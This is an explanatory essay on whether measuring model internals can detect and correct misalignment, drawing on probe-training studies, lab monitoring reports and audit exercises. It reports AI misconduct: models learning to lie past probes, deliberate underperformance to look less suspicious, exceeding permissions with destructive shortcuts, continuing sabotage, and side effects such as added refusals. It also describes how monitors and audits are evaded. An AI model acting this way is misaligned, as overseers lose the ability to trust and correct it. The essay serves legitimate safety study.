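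So internals were useful for at least one fault and unnecessary for others. When the agents did use internals, they used them more to change the model's behavior than to diagnose it. A direction computed from sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers lets an agent push a model away from sycophancy, but it doesn't explain why the model is sycophantic. Each agent wrote down a theory of the fault before training, but whether the method was kept depended on its score, not on a measurement that tested the theory.

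One of the human proposals, on deception under pressure in Gemma-2-2B, links diagnosis and treatment more closely. It cited a study in which researchers copied activations from a neutral version of a prompt into a run with a pressured version. The model then resisted the pressure 86% of the time, up from 49%. This suggests that the model had the right answer available but that the pressure kept it from giving that answer. If so, a sensible treatment is to train the model to answer pressured questions as it answers neutral ones. According to the proposal, such training raised resistance from about 49% to 62%. If the two experiments used the same measure, as the matching starting points suggest, training achieved about a third of the gain from copying activations.

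That experiment on internals did point to a remedy, and the remedy was good, because the agents' best method for correcting deception used the same basic idea. But the agent also had the idea from published work on training models to be consistent, so the internal evidence supported the remedy but wasn't the only way to find it.

### When the score improves for the wrong reason

Choosing fixes by their scores works only if the scores reflect the underlying fault rather than one symptom of it. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others it closed 2% and −12%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse.

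Correcting a fault can also make a model worse at other things. The winning methods passed a check on general ability, but the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check rejected a method only if the drop was larger than about 11 to 13 points, because it had too few test questions to distinguish smaller drops from chance.

In a longer experiment, agents tried to correct ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The method with the highest score, 48.0, made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The best method that avoided this and other side effects scored 21.6. Chen and colleagues caught the problem because they had expected that a method might appear to succeed this way and measured refusals separately. They did not need access to the model's internals to do this.

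It is harder to guess how a treatment might fail when the fault is rare, new or concealed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents can't correct a fault that has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the danger extends to research whose quality people struggle to judge. Even if the AI agents doing the research don't try to sabotage it, their results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A developer would then confidently deploy a misaligned model.

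This can happen when a model recognises that it is being tested. In the experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model show more awareness of being tested, but they measured that awareness by having a judge read the transcripts. A model that recognised the audits without saying so would pass this check, and its better score might mean only that it behaved well during audits. An internal measurement that was not used to choose the treatment might help show whether this was the case, provided that it still worked on the treated model.

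## Does a measurement stay reliable when models are trained on it?

The most direct way to correct a model using a measurement is to train the model on that measurement. For example, a developer can lower the model's reward whenever a probe indicates deception, and training then adjusts the weights until the probe's scores fall. The scores may fall because the model has stopped deceiving people, or because it still deceives them but the probe no longer detects it. Both outcomes earn the same reward, so training may make the probe unreliable without removing the deception.

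If a measurement becomes less reliable when models are trained on it, that is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) quotes the usual version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law applies to any measurement that training can influence, whether it is based on a model's activations or its words.

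### What a clean reading is worth

Developers guard against a similar problem with a test set. A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers judge it on examples they held back. Many safety researchers want to keep measurements of internals out of training for the same reason, so that the measurements remain a reliable check on alignment.

Bayes' rule shows what is at stake. For a model that an instrument doesn't flag,

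odds of misalignment after = odds before × P(clean | misaligned) / P(clean | aligned)

The hypothetical instrument flags 75% of misaligned models and 20% of aligned ones, so a misaligned model is about 0.31 times as likely as an aligned one to get a clean reading (0.25/0.80). This is why a clean reading lowered the chance of misalignment from 10% to 3.4%.

Now suppose a developer has 1,000 models, 100 of them misaligned, and an instrument that flags 75 of the misaligned ones. The developer trains all the models on the instrument's reading until it flags none of them. Every model then gets a clean reading whether or not it is misaligned, so a clean reading no longer changes the odds. If training corrected all 75 of the misaligned models that used to be flagged, 2.5% of the models are still misaligned, and if it corrected none of them, 10% are. The developer can't tell from the readings which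 of these happened, because all 1,000 are clean in both cases.

Discarding flagged models is safer than training on the flag. If the models are independent, one that passes still has a 3.4% chance of being misaligned. But if a developer's training method always produces misaligned models, each has a 25% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes in ten attempts is 94%. Olah's proposed audit, in which developers discard a dangerous model and try again, has this weakness unless they also count the discarded models as evidence about the training method.

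### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, tested how much of this happens in practice. They studied preference learning, in which labellers choose between two answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. They simulated cheap labellers, who preferred a lie to the truth if they didn't notice the lie, and expensive labellers, who recognised every lie and preferred the truth.

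The answers came from DolusChat, which has about 65,000 pairs. In one example, an app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. One reply admits the incident and the other denies it. Cundy and Gleave fitted a probe to 5% of the examples, using the correct labels, and ran it on the rest. An expensive labeller reviewed whatever the probe flagged. They gave a truthful answer a value of 1, a lie that the probe missed 2, and a lie that it caught −1, and drew the labellers' choices from

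P(truth preferred) = e^R(truth) / (e^R(truth) + e^R(lie))

where R is the value. A missed lie thus beats the truth 73% of the time. A caught lie beats it 12% of the time by this formula, although the paper gives 5%.

If the probe catches a share t of lies, a lie is worth 2 − 3t on average, compared with 1 for the truth, so lying is worth more only when t is below one third. The probes in the study caught more than half of lies, so a model whose lies were caught at the average rate would do best by telling the truth. But a lie that the probe misses is worth twice as much as the truth, so the model still has an incentive to deceive.

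The researchers compared two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the fixed pairs of answers. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several new answers to each prompt, and a second model, trained on the labellers' choices, scores them. The table shows how often three of the resulting models lied on 100 test prompts.

| Training method | Share of lies the probe caught | Answers that were lies |
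|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, lied in 22% of its answers. So training with a lie detector made two of the models more honest and the third far less honest.

With GRPO, the change from mostly honest to mostly deceptive models was abrupt and came at a sensitivity between 60% and 75%. The paper gives different figures in different places. With DPO, lying increased gradually as sensitivity fell and stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities.

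The outcome also depended on how strongly training penalized the model for moving away from a reference model that seldom lied. At a probe sensitivity of about 70%, a strong penalty brought the rate of lying in models trained with GRPO towards zero, while with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were lies that the probe missed. At about 90% sensitivity, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

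A developer could move between these ranges just by changing the threshold. The same probe caught about 68% of lies at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and about 91% at 1%. Every false alarm leads to an expensive review, so developers have a financial reason to choose the stricter threshold, which is the riskier one for training. In a cheaper version without the review, the researchers penalised everything the probe flagged. Preliminary results were similar up to a sensitivity of about 90%, but above that lying increased again as false alarms became common.

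The probe's score still held some information about lying after training. The model that lied in 93% of its answers nearly always scored below the threshold used in training, but many of its lies scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but raised more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a sensitivity above 90% on the relevant kind of data, methods such as DPO that involve less exploration, a strong penalty, and a separate monitor held out of training. Sensitivity is easy to check in DolusChat, where a lie is any statement that the prompt contradicts. For strategic deception, nobody has reliable labels for calculating it, and the detectors in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* flagged less than 10% of spontaneous lies. A developer could easily believe that a detector's sensitivity was above 90% when it wasn't.

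How the results extend to larger models is also unclear. Probes improved with model size, from an AUROC of 0.981 for a model with one billion weights to 0.995 for one with 70 billion. But when Cundy and Gleave used a more capable scoring model, training needed a more sensitive probe to produce honesty. The models they trained had at most eight billion weights and showed no clear trend with size.

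### Rewarding corrections

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, had a better result with hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model states as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked the factual claims in Gemma's long answers, and the researchers fitted probes to predict its verdicts.
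2. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and this score formed part of Gemma's reward. These probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, whose weights training never changed.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations with the same monitoring and corrections, so about half of the improvement required no training on the probes.

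The probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections, the success rate was nearly the same whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model. Gemma made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so it had not simply become more cautious. Gemini supplied the original labels and judged the results, so its mistakes could affect both, although the researchers also checked samples by hand. They acknowledge that the probes might fail after further training.

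The frozen copy can't fully explain the difference between the two studies, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations. The incentives may matter more, since Cundy and Gleave's labellers preferred lies that the probe missed, whereas Goodfire's reward didn't favour false corrections over true ones.

Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* gives a general argument that fits both results. Training tends to take the easiest route to a higher reward. The instrument therefore has to be very robust if the model can do well only by defeating it, but if good behaviour is also rewarded, defeating it only has to be harder than behaving well.

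### Whether to keep instruments out of training

Opponents of training on internals often call it "the most forbidden technique", after Zvi Mowshowitz's essay of that name. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* states the worry as a general rule, that optimisation pressure on any interpretability technique eventually degrades it. One of Nanda's critics argued that internals are the last thing developers can check. If developers train on behaviour, they can still check the written reasoning, and after that the internals. If they also train on the internals and the bad readings disappear, they may have nothing left to check the new readings against.

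The same critic expects companies to use any profitable technique until somebody proves it harmful, and considers this the wrong burden of proof. This is a reason for caution even if the technique often works, because its failures would be hard to see.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that training a model directly against a probe ruins the probe. The company proposes instead to control what the model learns from each example. Suppose a training text solves a maths problem in the voice of a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to estimate which features the text would strengthen, and wants developers to be able to keep the maths and reject the pirate talk. It reports that deleting the pirate directions from the training update fails, but that other methods have worked in its experiments so far.

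Goodfire suggests using different instruments for the final check than for training. Sparse autoencoders take little enough compute to run throughout training, while activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model at length could be kept for the end. Whether this works depends on how independent the instruments are. Suppose training on one instrument left all 100 misaligned models misaligned. A clean reading from a second instrument, as good as the first was before training, would still lower the chance of misalignment from 10% to 3.4%. If training had also reduced the second instrument's sensitivity to 20%, the same as its false-positive rate, a clean reading would leave the chance at 10%. Goodfire admits that its tools may share assumptions about how networks represent information, which would make them less independent, and that all its proposed solutions are still hypothetical.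 It also has a commercial interest in the success of those solutions.

Nanda would decide case by case whether to train on a model's internals. He argues that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. He worries more about training on a probe that researchers keep refitting than on a frozen one, because he expects refitting to make the model harder to read with any probe. After training on a frozen probe, researchers could probably fit a new one. He also worries less about training for goals such as tidier code than about trying to train out deception, where losing a reliable probe would matter most.

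Nanda also doubts that there is much of a test set to protect yet, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. This weakens the case for banning the research, but not the case for keeping instruments out of the training of important models. Training a model on today's probes may make better future probes less informative about that model, and Nanda lists whether this happens as an open question.

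### What the laboratories do

The companies' clearest rule concerns written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is an output. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that, like activations, this reasoning may contain information that the final answer has been trained to leave out, such as an intention to misbehave, when developers don't train on the reasoning directly. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising such thoughts can lead a model to hide its intent, and advised against applying strong optimisation pressure to them. The guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026 include a rule that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

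Companies have broken this rule by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives scores. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well monitors could read those models, though it couldn't rule out effects harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed in its outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A company can therefore fail to hold back a source of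 evidence as it intended and not find out until much later.

OpenAI describes its tools for reading activations as monitors. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that classifiers read the activations at every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which can alert staff to pause a run. By late October, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the most advanced reinforcement-learning runs skipped this first screening and went straight to an AI reviewer.

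A probe's readings can influence training even when the probe isn't part of the reward. If staff change a training run after each alarm until the alarms stop, they are selecting for clean readings by hand. This selection is much weaker than in Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs, which scored 150,000 answers each, but it acts in the same direction. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs. If OpenAI changes a run because of what Goodfire finds, it will need a different measurement to check the result.

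## Can measurement show that a model is safe?

A developer can check a finished model with an instrument that was not used in training. If the instrument detects no fault, that is some evidence that the model has none, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often the instrument misses faults. The examples below use assumed error rates because nobody can yet measure an instrument's error rates on real deception.

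### Rare deception and false alarms

Suppose a detector flags 95% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones, and 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive. A million responses then contain 100 deceptive ones, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest responses. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged responses, or about 0.9%, are deceptive.

Perfect sensitivity would raise that share only to 1%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to 49%. When faults are rare, reducing false alarms therefore helps more than improving sensitivity.

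Of the roughly 990,000 responses that the detector passes, five are deceptive. That is about 1 in 198,000, so deception is 20 times rarer among them than it was at the start. This would satisfy a developer who worries about the general level of dishonesty, but five are still too many if a single deceptive response could do great damage.

Anthropic faces this problem when it monitors its own staff's use of Claude Mythos Preview. Its monitors are copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that read transcripts, not activations, but the same arithmetic applies. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the risks from Mythos Preview, one monitor flags about 1% of the internal traffic it reads. A second stage discards 95% of those flags, which leaves a manageable number for a researcher, about 30 summaries a week. To test the second stage, Anthropic mixed five transcripts of staged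 attacks into a day's traffic, and four of them reached the researcher. With only five cases, the true share of attacks that get through to the researcher could be anywhere between 28% and 99%, so Anthropic doesn't know very precisely how many attacks the second stage misses.

The monitor's sensitivity also varies widely between kinds of cases. It flagged 97% of attempts at a secret side task in one benchmark. In a harder benchmark, it flagged 63% of attacks when 200,000 tokens of harmless text came first. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring system, and the monitor caught almost none of the attacks that used the best human strategy. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to find such strategies, because it doesn't know the monitor's weaknesses and gets no feedback on its attempts. The 97% figure is therefore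 useful only with an assumption about what the model knows. Lie detectors that read activations vary similarly, scoring high on instructed lies and low on spontaneous ones.

### What a clean audit leaves

An audit concerns the whole model instead of a single response. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model has a hidden aim at 10%, and the audit raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless models. If the audit detects 75% of hidden aims, a clean result leaves a chance of

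0.1 × 0.25 / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.8%

If the audit detects only 30% of models with a hidden aim, a clean result still leaves a 7.6% chance that the model has one, so the audit has changed the estimate little. The false-alarm rate has little effect here. A clean result is useful only if a model with a hidden aim would probably have failed the audit.

Auditing games let developers estimate an audit's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is s, the chance of finding n planted faults in a row is sⁿ. An audit with 75% sensitivity would have only a 4% chance of finding eleven in a row, so eleven straight successes are reasonable evidence that the sensitivity is higher. The table shows how many consecutive successes are needed to rule out a sensitivity below a given value at the usual 95% confidence level.

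| Sensitivity of the audit | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean result | Planted faults to find without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.6% | 3 |
| 75% | 2.8% | 11 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 299 |

Getting the chance down to 0.1% would therefore require planting about 300 faults and finding all of them. The planted faults would also have to resemble the real ones the developer fears, and no number of successes can show that they do.

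Anthropic's record is much shorter. In one exercise, researchers trained four variants of Claude Sonnet 4 to be subtly misaligned, and the company's automated audit rated all four as worse than their ordinary counterparts. In another, researchers trained three variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to undermine the company, and a person working with an automated agent identified all three and cleared two harmless models. In the most recent exercise, the audit missed the planted fault. If the eight faulty models count as one sample, seven detections in eight are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 53%. At that sensitivity, there would be a 5% chance of a hidden aim after a clean result.

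Even that may overstate how sensitive these audits are. Anthropic notes that it has made extensive efforts to hide the fault in only one of its major exercises, an earlier one with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5. Auditors did find that fault, but a record built mainly on faults that nobody tried hard to hide is a poor guide to how often an audit would catch well-hidden ones. These audits were largely behavioural, and one that relied on internals would need a similar record of its own.

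### No failures in 10,000 trials

Developers can also test a model many times and count failures. Suppose they run 10,000 trials and see none. The true failure rate could still be p, where

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.0003. In other words, a model that fails 3 times in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through all the trials without a failure. For n clean trials, the limit is roughly 3/n. A model that handles a million requests a day and fails at this rate would fail 300 times a day, and it would take about three million clean trials to bring the limit down to one in a million.

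Some behaviour that worries Anthropic is about this rare. Mythos Preview sometimes gets round obstacles in ways its users didn't want. Anthropic's monitoring pipeline found the model being dishonest about such actions, or trying to make them harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of completions, or two in a million. At that rate, a test with 10,000 completions has a 2% chance of containing any examples. Anthropic could see this behaviour because it monitored real use at very large scale. Even so, the figure includes only the cases that the pipeline noticed.

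Rare misbehaviour would be less worrying if a model that did it once could be relied on to do it again, because the developer would get more chances to catch it. Anthropic argues that this is likely for most of the attacks it considers. Suppose a model has n good opportunities and attacks with probability p at each, independently. The chance that it attacks exactly once is

np(1 − p)^(n−1)

The chance that the model attacks exactly once is largest when p = 1/n, where it is about 37% for large n. So the chance that the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice is at least about 63%.

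That result is correct, but it gives less support than it seems to. More than half of the 63% is the chance that the model never attacks. Among models with this attack rate that attack at least once, 58% attack exactly once, and that share is larger if p is lower. Several attacks are more likely than one only if the model would average more than about 1.3 attacks. A model that attacks very rarely will therefore usually give its monitors only one chance.

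The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use, which they aren't if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

### Two instruments with the same blind spot

A second instrument helps only if it catches models that the first one misses. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden aim, and two instruments each detect 75% of hidden aims and raise false alarms for 5% of harmless models. A clean result from the first instrument lowers the chance to about 3%. If the instruments' errors are independent, a clean result from the second lowers it further, to 0.8%. If the second misses exactly the models that the first one misses, the chance stays at about 3%.

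However good the instruments are, reading activations and watching behaviour both depend on the inputs chosen, so both can miss what a model does on other inputs. Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. In coherent misalignment, a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent lies behind most of what the model does, even if it usually behaves well. In context-dependent misalignment, something misaligned appears only on certain inputs, and the model is genuinely harmless on the rest. As a rough measure of coherence, Anthropic suggests the share of inputs that would trigger misaligned computation, as judged by someone with perfect interpretability.

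If that share is 1 in 100,000, an audit with 10,000 randomly chosen inputs has only a 9.5% chance of including one that matters. On all the others, the activations would contain no sign of misalignment, so even a perfect method of reading them would find nothing. If the misalignment is coherent, however, the activations may look suspicious on ordinary inputs while the transcripts look fine. Reading activations has the best chance of catching something that behavioural tests miss in this case.

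The planted fault that Anthropic's audit missed was context-dependent. The model inserted bugs into code only after somebody had used it across several contexts with the same external memory file. Anthropic's monitors could detect the bad behaviour once it occurred, and its training monitors could detect the data that caused it. The audit failed because it never created the situation that triggered the behaviour. An activation oracle or a probe applied to the same conversations might well have failed for the same reason.

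### What a dictionary leaves out

A complete account of the weights could in principle close this gap, but current accounts are far from complete. Even very large sparse autoencoders (SAEs) omit information that affects a model's output. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

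SAEs tested on artificial activations mostly missed the rare directions, because training rewards an SAE very little for learning them. Suppose a feature is active at one token in 10,000 and, when active, accounts for 10% of the variance in the activation. Leaving it out of the dictionary lowers the overall score by only 0.001 percentage points.

An SAE with a good score can also leave out a lot. If activations have 4,096 dimensions and the variance is spread evenly across them, an SAE that explains 80% of the variance misses as much as about 800 dimensions contain. Researchers can fit a probe to this remainder to look for a specific property, but they first need labelled examples of that property.

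Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah's worry that a large part of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". The features that researchers do find can also be less precise than their labels. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that researchers took to mean "God" might respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, and sometimes to text with no apparent connection.

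### Whether most neurons are already readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had been too pessimistic about coverage. He had contributed to that pessimism in 2020, when he and other researchers described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It became a standard example of one neuron representing unrelated concepts, and such examples are a major reason researchers turned from neurons to SAEs.

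Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reinterprets the neuron that responds to cats and cars as a detector of V shapes. An article in the Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is better evidence than a description that fits only cats and cars, because the V-shape account also explains the response to pool tables and correctly excludes the other two objects.

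He thinks most apparent mixtures arise through what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron that has learned one thing goes on to learn related things. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz quotes another example from the essay, a neuron that responded to words with "pr", strings of computer code and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the strings, they turned out to contain "pr" words too.

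His figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They count "neuron poles", which treat the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related functions. He doesn't yet understand the other 2–4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, but when the press covered his essay, the technical paper meant to support it hadn't appeared.

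Some readers compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata had interpreted in 2023. Mowshowitz points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one was for GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model with 307,200 neurons. Cammarata now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so sampling isn't the main uncertainty. "Has one main meaning" is probably an easier standard to meet than whatever standard was applied to explanations in 2023.

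Nanda made a similar complaint. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still seemed to him to mix meanings. With enough imagination, a person or a language model can find a common theme in almost any set of texts. In a fair test, the investigator would predict new texts that activate the neuron, then run the same procedure on neurons in a network with random weights. The comparison with random weights matters because SAE features from random transformers had already scored surprisingly well on a similar test.

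Nanda's other objection would remain even if every label were right. In his deliberately silly example, as paraphrased by the Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Such combinations are hard to rule out, because GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs and a plan might involve hundreds of neurons at once. A safety claim has to cover what the network does when many neurons act together, which labels for single neurons don't describe.

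Cammarata partly anticipates this. He wants to study the mechanisms and the data flowing between them as well as list the neurons, and he argues that each explanation constrains the ones around it, as answers in a crossword do. On this view, understanding the whole network may be easier than extracting one vague concept such as deception, because "deception" probably consists of smaller parts that nobody would think to look for. The idea is attractive, and a good map of the neurons would help people find faults. But the last step of his argument is that this might be most of what interpretability needs, and he calls that step highly speculative.

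The small remainder matters most for a claim of safety. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2–4% of them is 40,000 to 80,000. Nobody knows whether the dangerous part of a model would be as easy to read as the average part. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and 90% coverage with one main job per pole is still incomplete.

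### Proving things about small networks

A mathematical proof would avoid the problem of untried inputs. For a small enough network, one can prove a claim by checking every possible input. If the input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible lists, and a computer can run the network on all of them. A language model has far too many possible prompts to check this way, even if they are limited to ten tokens.

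A compact proof uses an understanding of the network to cover many inputs at once. Suppose a network has to name the largest number in a list of four, and does so by adding up evidence from each position. Someone studies the weights and finds that the largest number always contributes at least 5 points in favour of the right answer, while each of the other three can take away at most 1.5. The total can't fall below 0.5, which proves that the network is always right without running it on any lists.

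If each of the other numbers could take away 2 points, the worst case would be −1 and the proof would fail. The network might still be right on every list, because the three worst contributions might never occur together. Proving that requires a better understanding of how they interact.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a list and constructed 102 strategies for proving a lower limit on their accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave limits closer to the true accuracy. This offers a way to measure an explanation's quality, because leaving out something important makes the proof longer or the limit it proves less accurate.

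The main obstacle was "structureless errors", small leftover terms that follow no pattern. Suppose there are 100 of them, each either +0.1 or −0.1. Most will usually cancel, leaving a total of around 1 in size, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 10. As calculations pass through more layers, these allowances accumulate until the proof guarantees nothing useful.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, has aimed for estimates instead of guarantees. An estimate can assume that the leftover terms mostly cancel. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular token that was too rare to show up in ordinary sampling.

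One of their methods, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and uses it to estimate how likely extreme values are. For example, suppose the model produces a harmful output whenever an internal score exceeds 6. In 10,000 samples, the score has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no value above 5. Sampling alone shows only that the harmful output occurs less often than about 3 times in 10,000. If the score follows a normal distribution, the estimated probability is about one in a billion.

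That estimate depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. A distribution with the same average and standard deviation but thicker tails (the Laplace distribution) gives about 1 in 10,000. The 10,000 samples would be enough to distinguish the two shapes, but they couldn't reveal a backdoor that pushes the score to 20 whenever a certain phrase appears, because none of them contains the phrase.

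The other method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then adjusts its estimate to account for the search. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, it did better than activation extrapolation, which relies more on the distribution of internal values, and both did better than ordinary sampling. The networks had one, two or four layers, and the rare event was the production of a single token on inputs from a precisely defined distribution. This task is much simpler than estimating how often a model with hundreds of billions of weights will sabotage a research project.

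Besides the difference in size, safety is harder to specify. A mathematician can write down properties such as "the output is the largest number in the list" or "the next token is 'the'", but nobody has written down "the model doesn't deceive its users" in a form that a proof could use. Nor has anyone written down a probability distribution for everything that users will ask. Cryptographic results on backdoors also imply that no efficient inspection, even of the complete weights, is guaranteed to find every deliberately planted fault.

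### What lies outside the network

A model proven never to intend harm could still cause it. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs on Anthropic's systems by accident, and a perfect reading of its intentions would not have prevented this. Factors outside the model, such as which files it could reach and whether someone could restore them, limited the damage.

By Anthropic's measurements, Mythos Preview was both its best-aligned model and probably its riskiest in terms of alignment. Anthropic explains this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs. Similarly, Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview more access and checked its work less often because it was more capable and reliable, and measuring the model's activations would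 not reveal either change.

A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and on the state of the work it is given. In a simulated vending business where the models were explicitly told to maximise profit, an early version of Mythos Preview was substantially more aggressive than Claude Opus 4.6. An outside partner also gave an early version a research project that already contained small acts of sabotage and asked it to continue the project. It was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. An audit that used only projects without existing sabotage would not have found this.

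If something in one session triggered misalignment, the model could also try to spread it to other sessions by editing shared code, sending messages or asking users to post things. Anthropic thinks its staff or monitors would probably notice if a large piece of information that spreads misalignment reached hundreds of copies within a few days, because people and monitors read the text in these channels. It thinks a plan could also spread through agents on the open internet, where there is less monitoring, but regards this risk as low for a model with few outside users. Measuring the internals of a single copy would show at most one part of this process.

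Finally, the model that developers measure may not be the one they deploy. During the internal pilot of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw the model exceed its permissions and take destructive shortcuts, so it added training tasks that penalised such behaviour. All the severe incidents it reports came from versions before some of its most effective changes. This suggests the changes helped, but it also means that developers can't assume measurements of an earlier version's internals hold for the final one. The same question arises if, after the audit, the model is trained further, given a new tool or opened to a new kind of user.

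### What a safety case can take from internals

No single measurement can show that a model is safe, so developers have to combine several kinds of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Restricting the claim to a stated use makes it much easier to support. For example, an argument about a model that a company's staff use under supervision doesn't have to cover everything the public might do with it.

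Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview considers six ways in which the model might contribute to serious harm from inside the company, including sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code and copying its own weights to an outside computer. For each, the report assesses whether the model would try and whether it would succeed. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

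Anthropic's argument about whether the model would try starts from its assessment, which found no sign of a coherent hidden goal. This could be because the model has no unknown dangerous tendencies, because it has some and hid them, or because it has some that the assessment never brought out. Anthropic's case depends on showing that the second and third possibilities are unlikely.

Anthropic's case against deliberate hiding relies mainly on tests of what the model can do. When Mythos Preview had to complete a secret side task while writing out long reasoning, it succeeded without detection in about 3.8% of cases, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. It also failed to keep a password secret over long conversations. A model this bad at keeping secrets would probably have been caught if it were hiding something. Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses in this argument. The first is that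 the model could have done badly on purpose, and in one other evaluation it deliberately submitted a worse solution to look less suspicious. The second is that the tests put the secret in the prompt, which may make it harder to keep than an aim the model acquired in training.

Anthropic relies on real use during the internal pilot to catch tendencies that did not appear in testing. Because the work is real, there is no test for the model to recognize. But the pilot covered only the situations that came up, and Anthropic expects narrow faults, such as planted backdoors, to be especially hard to find.

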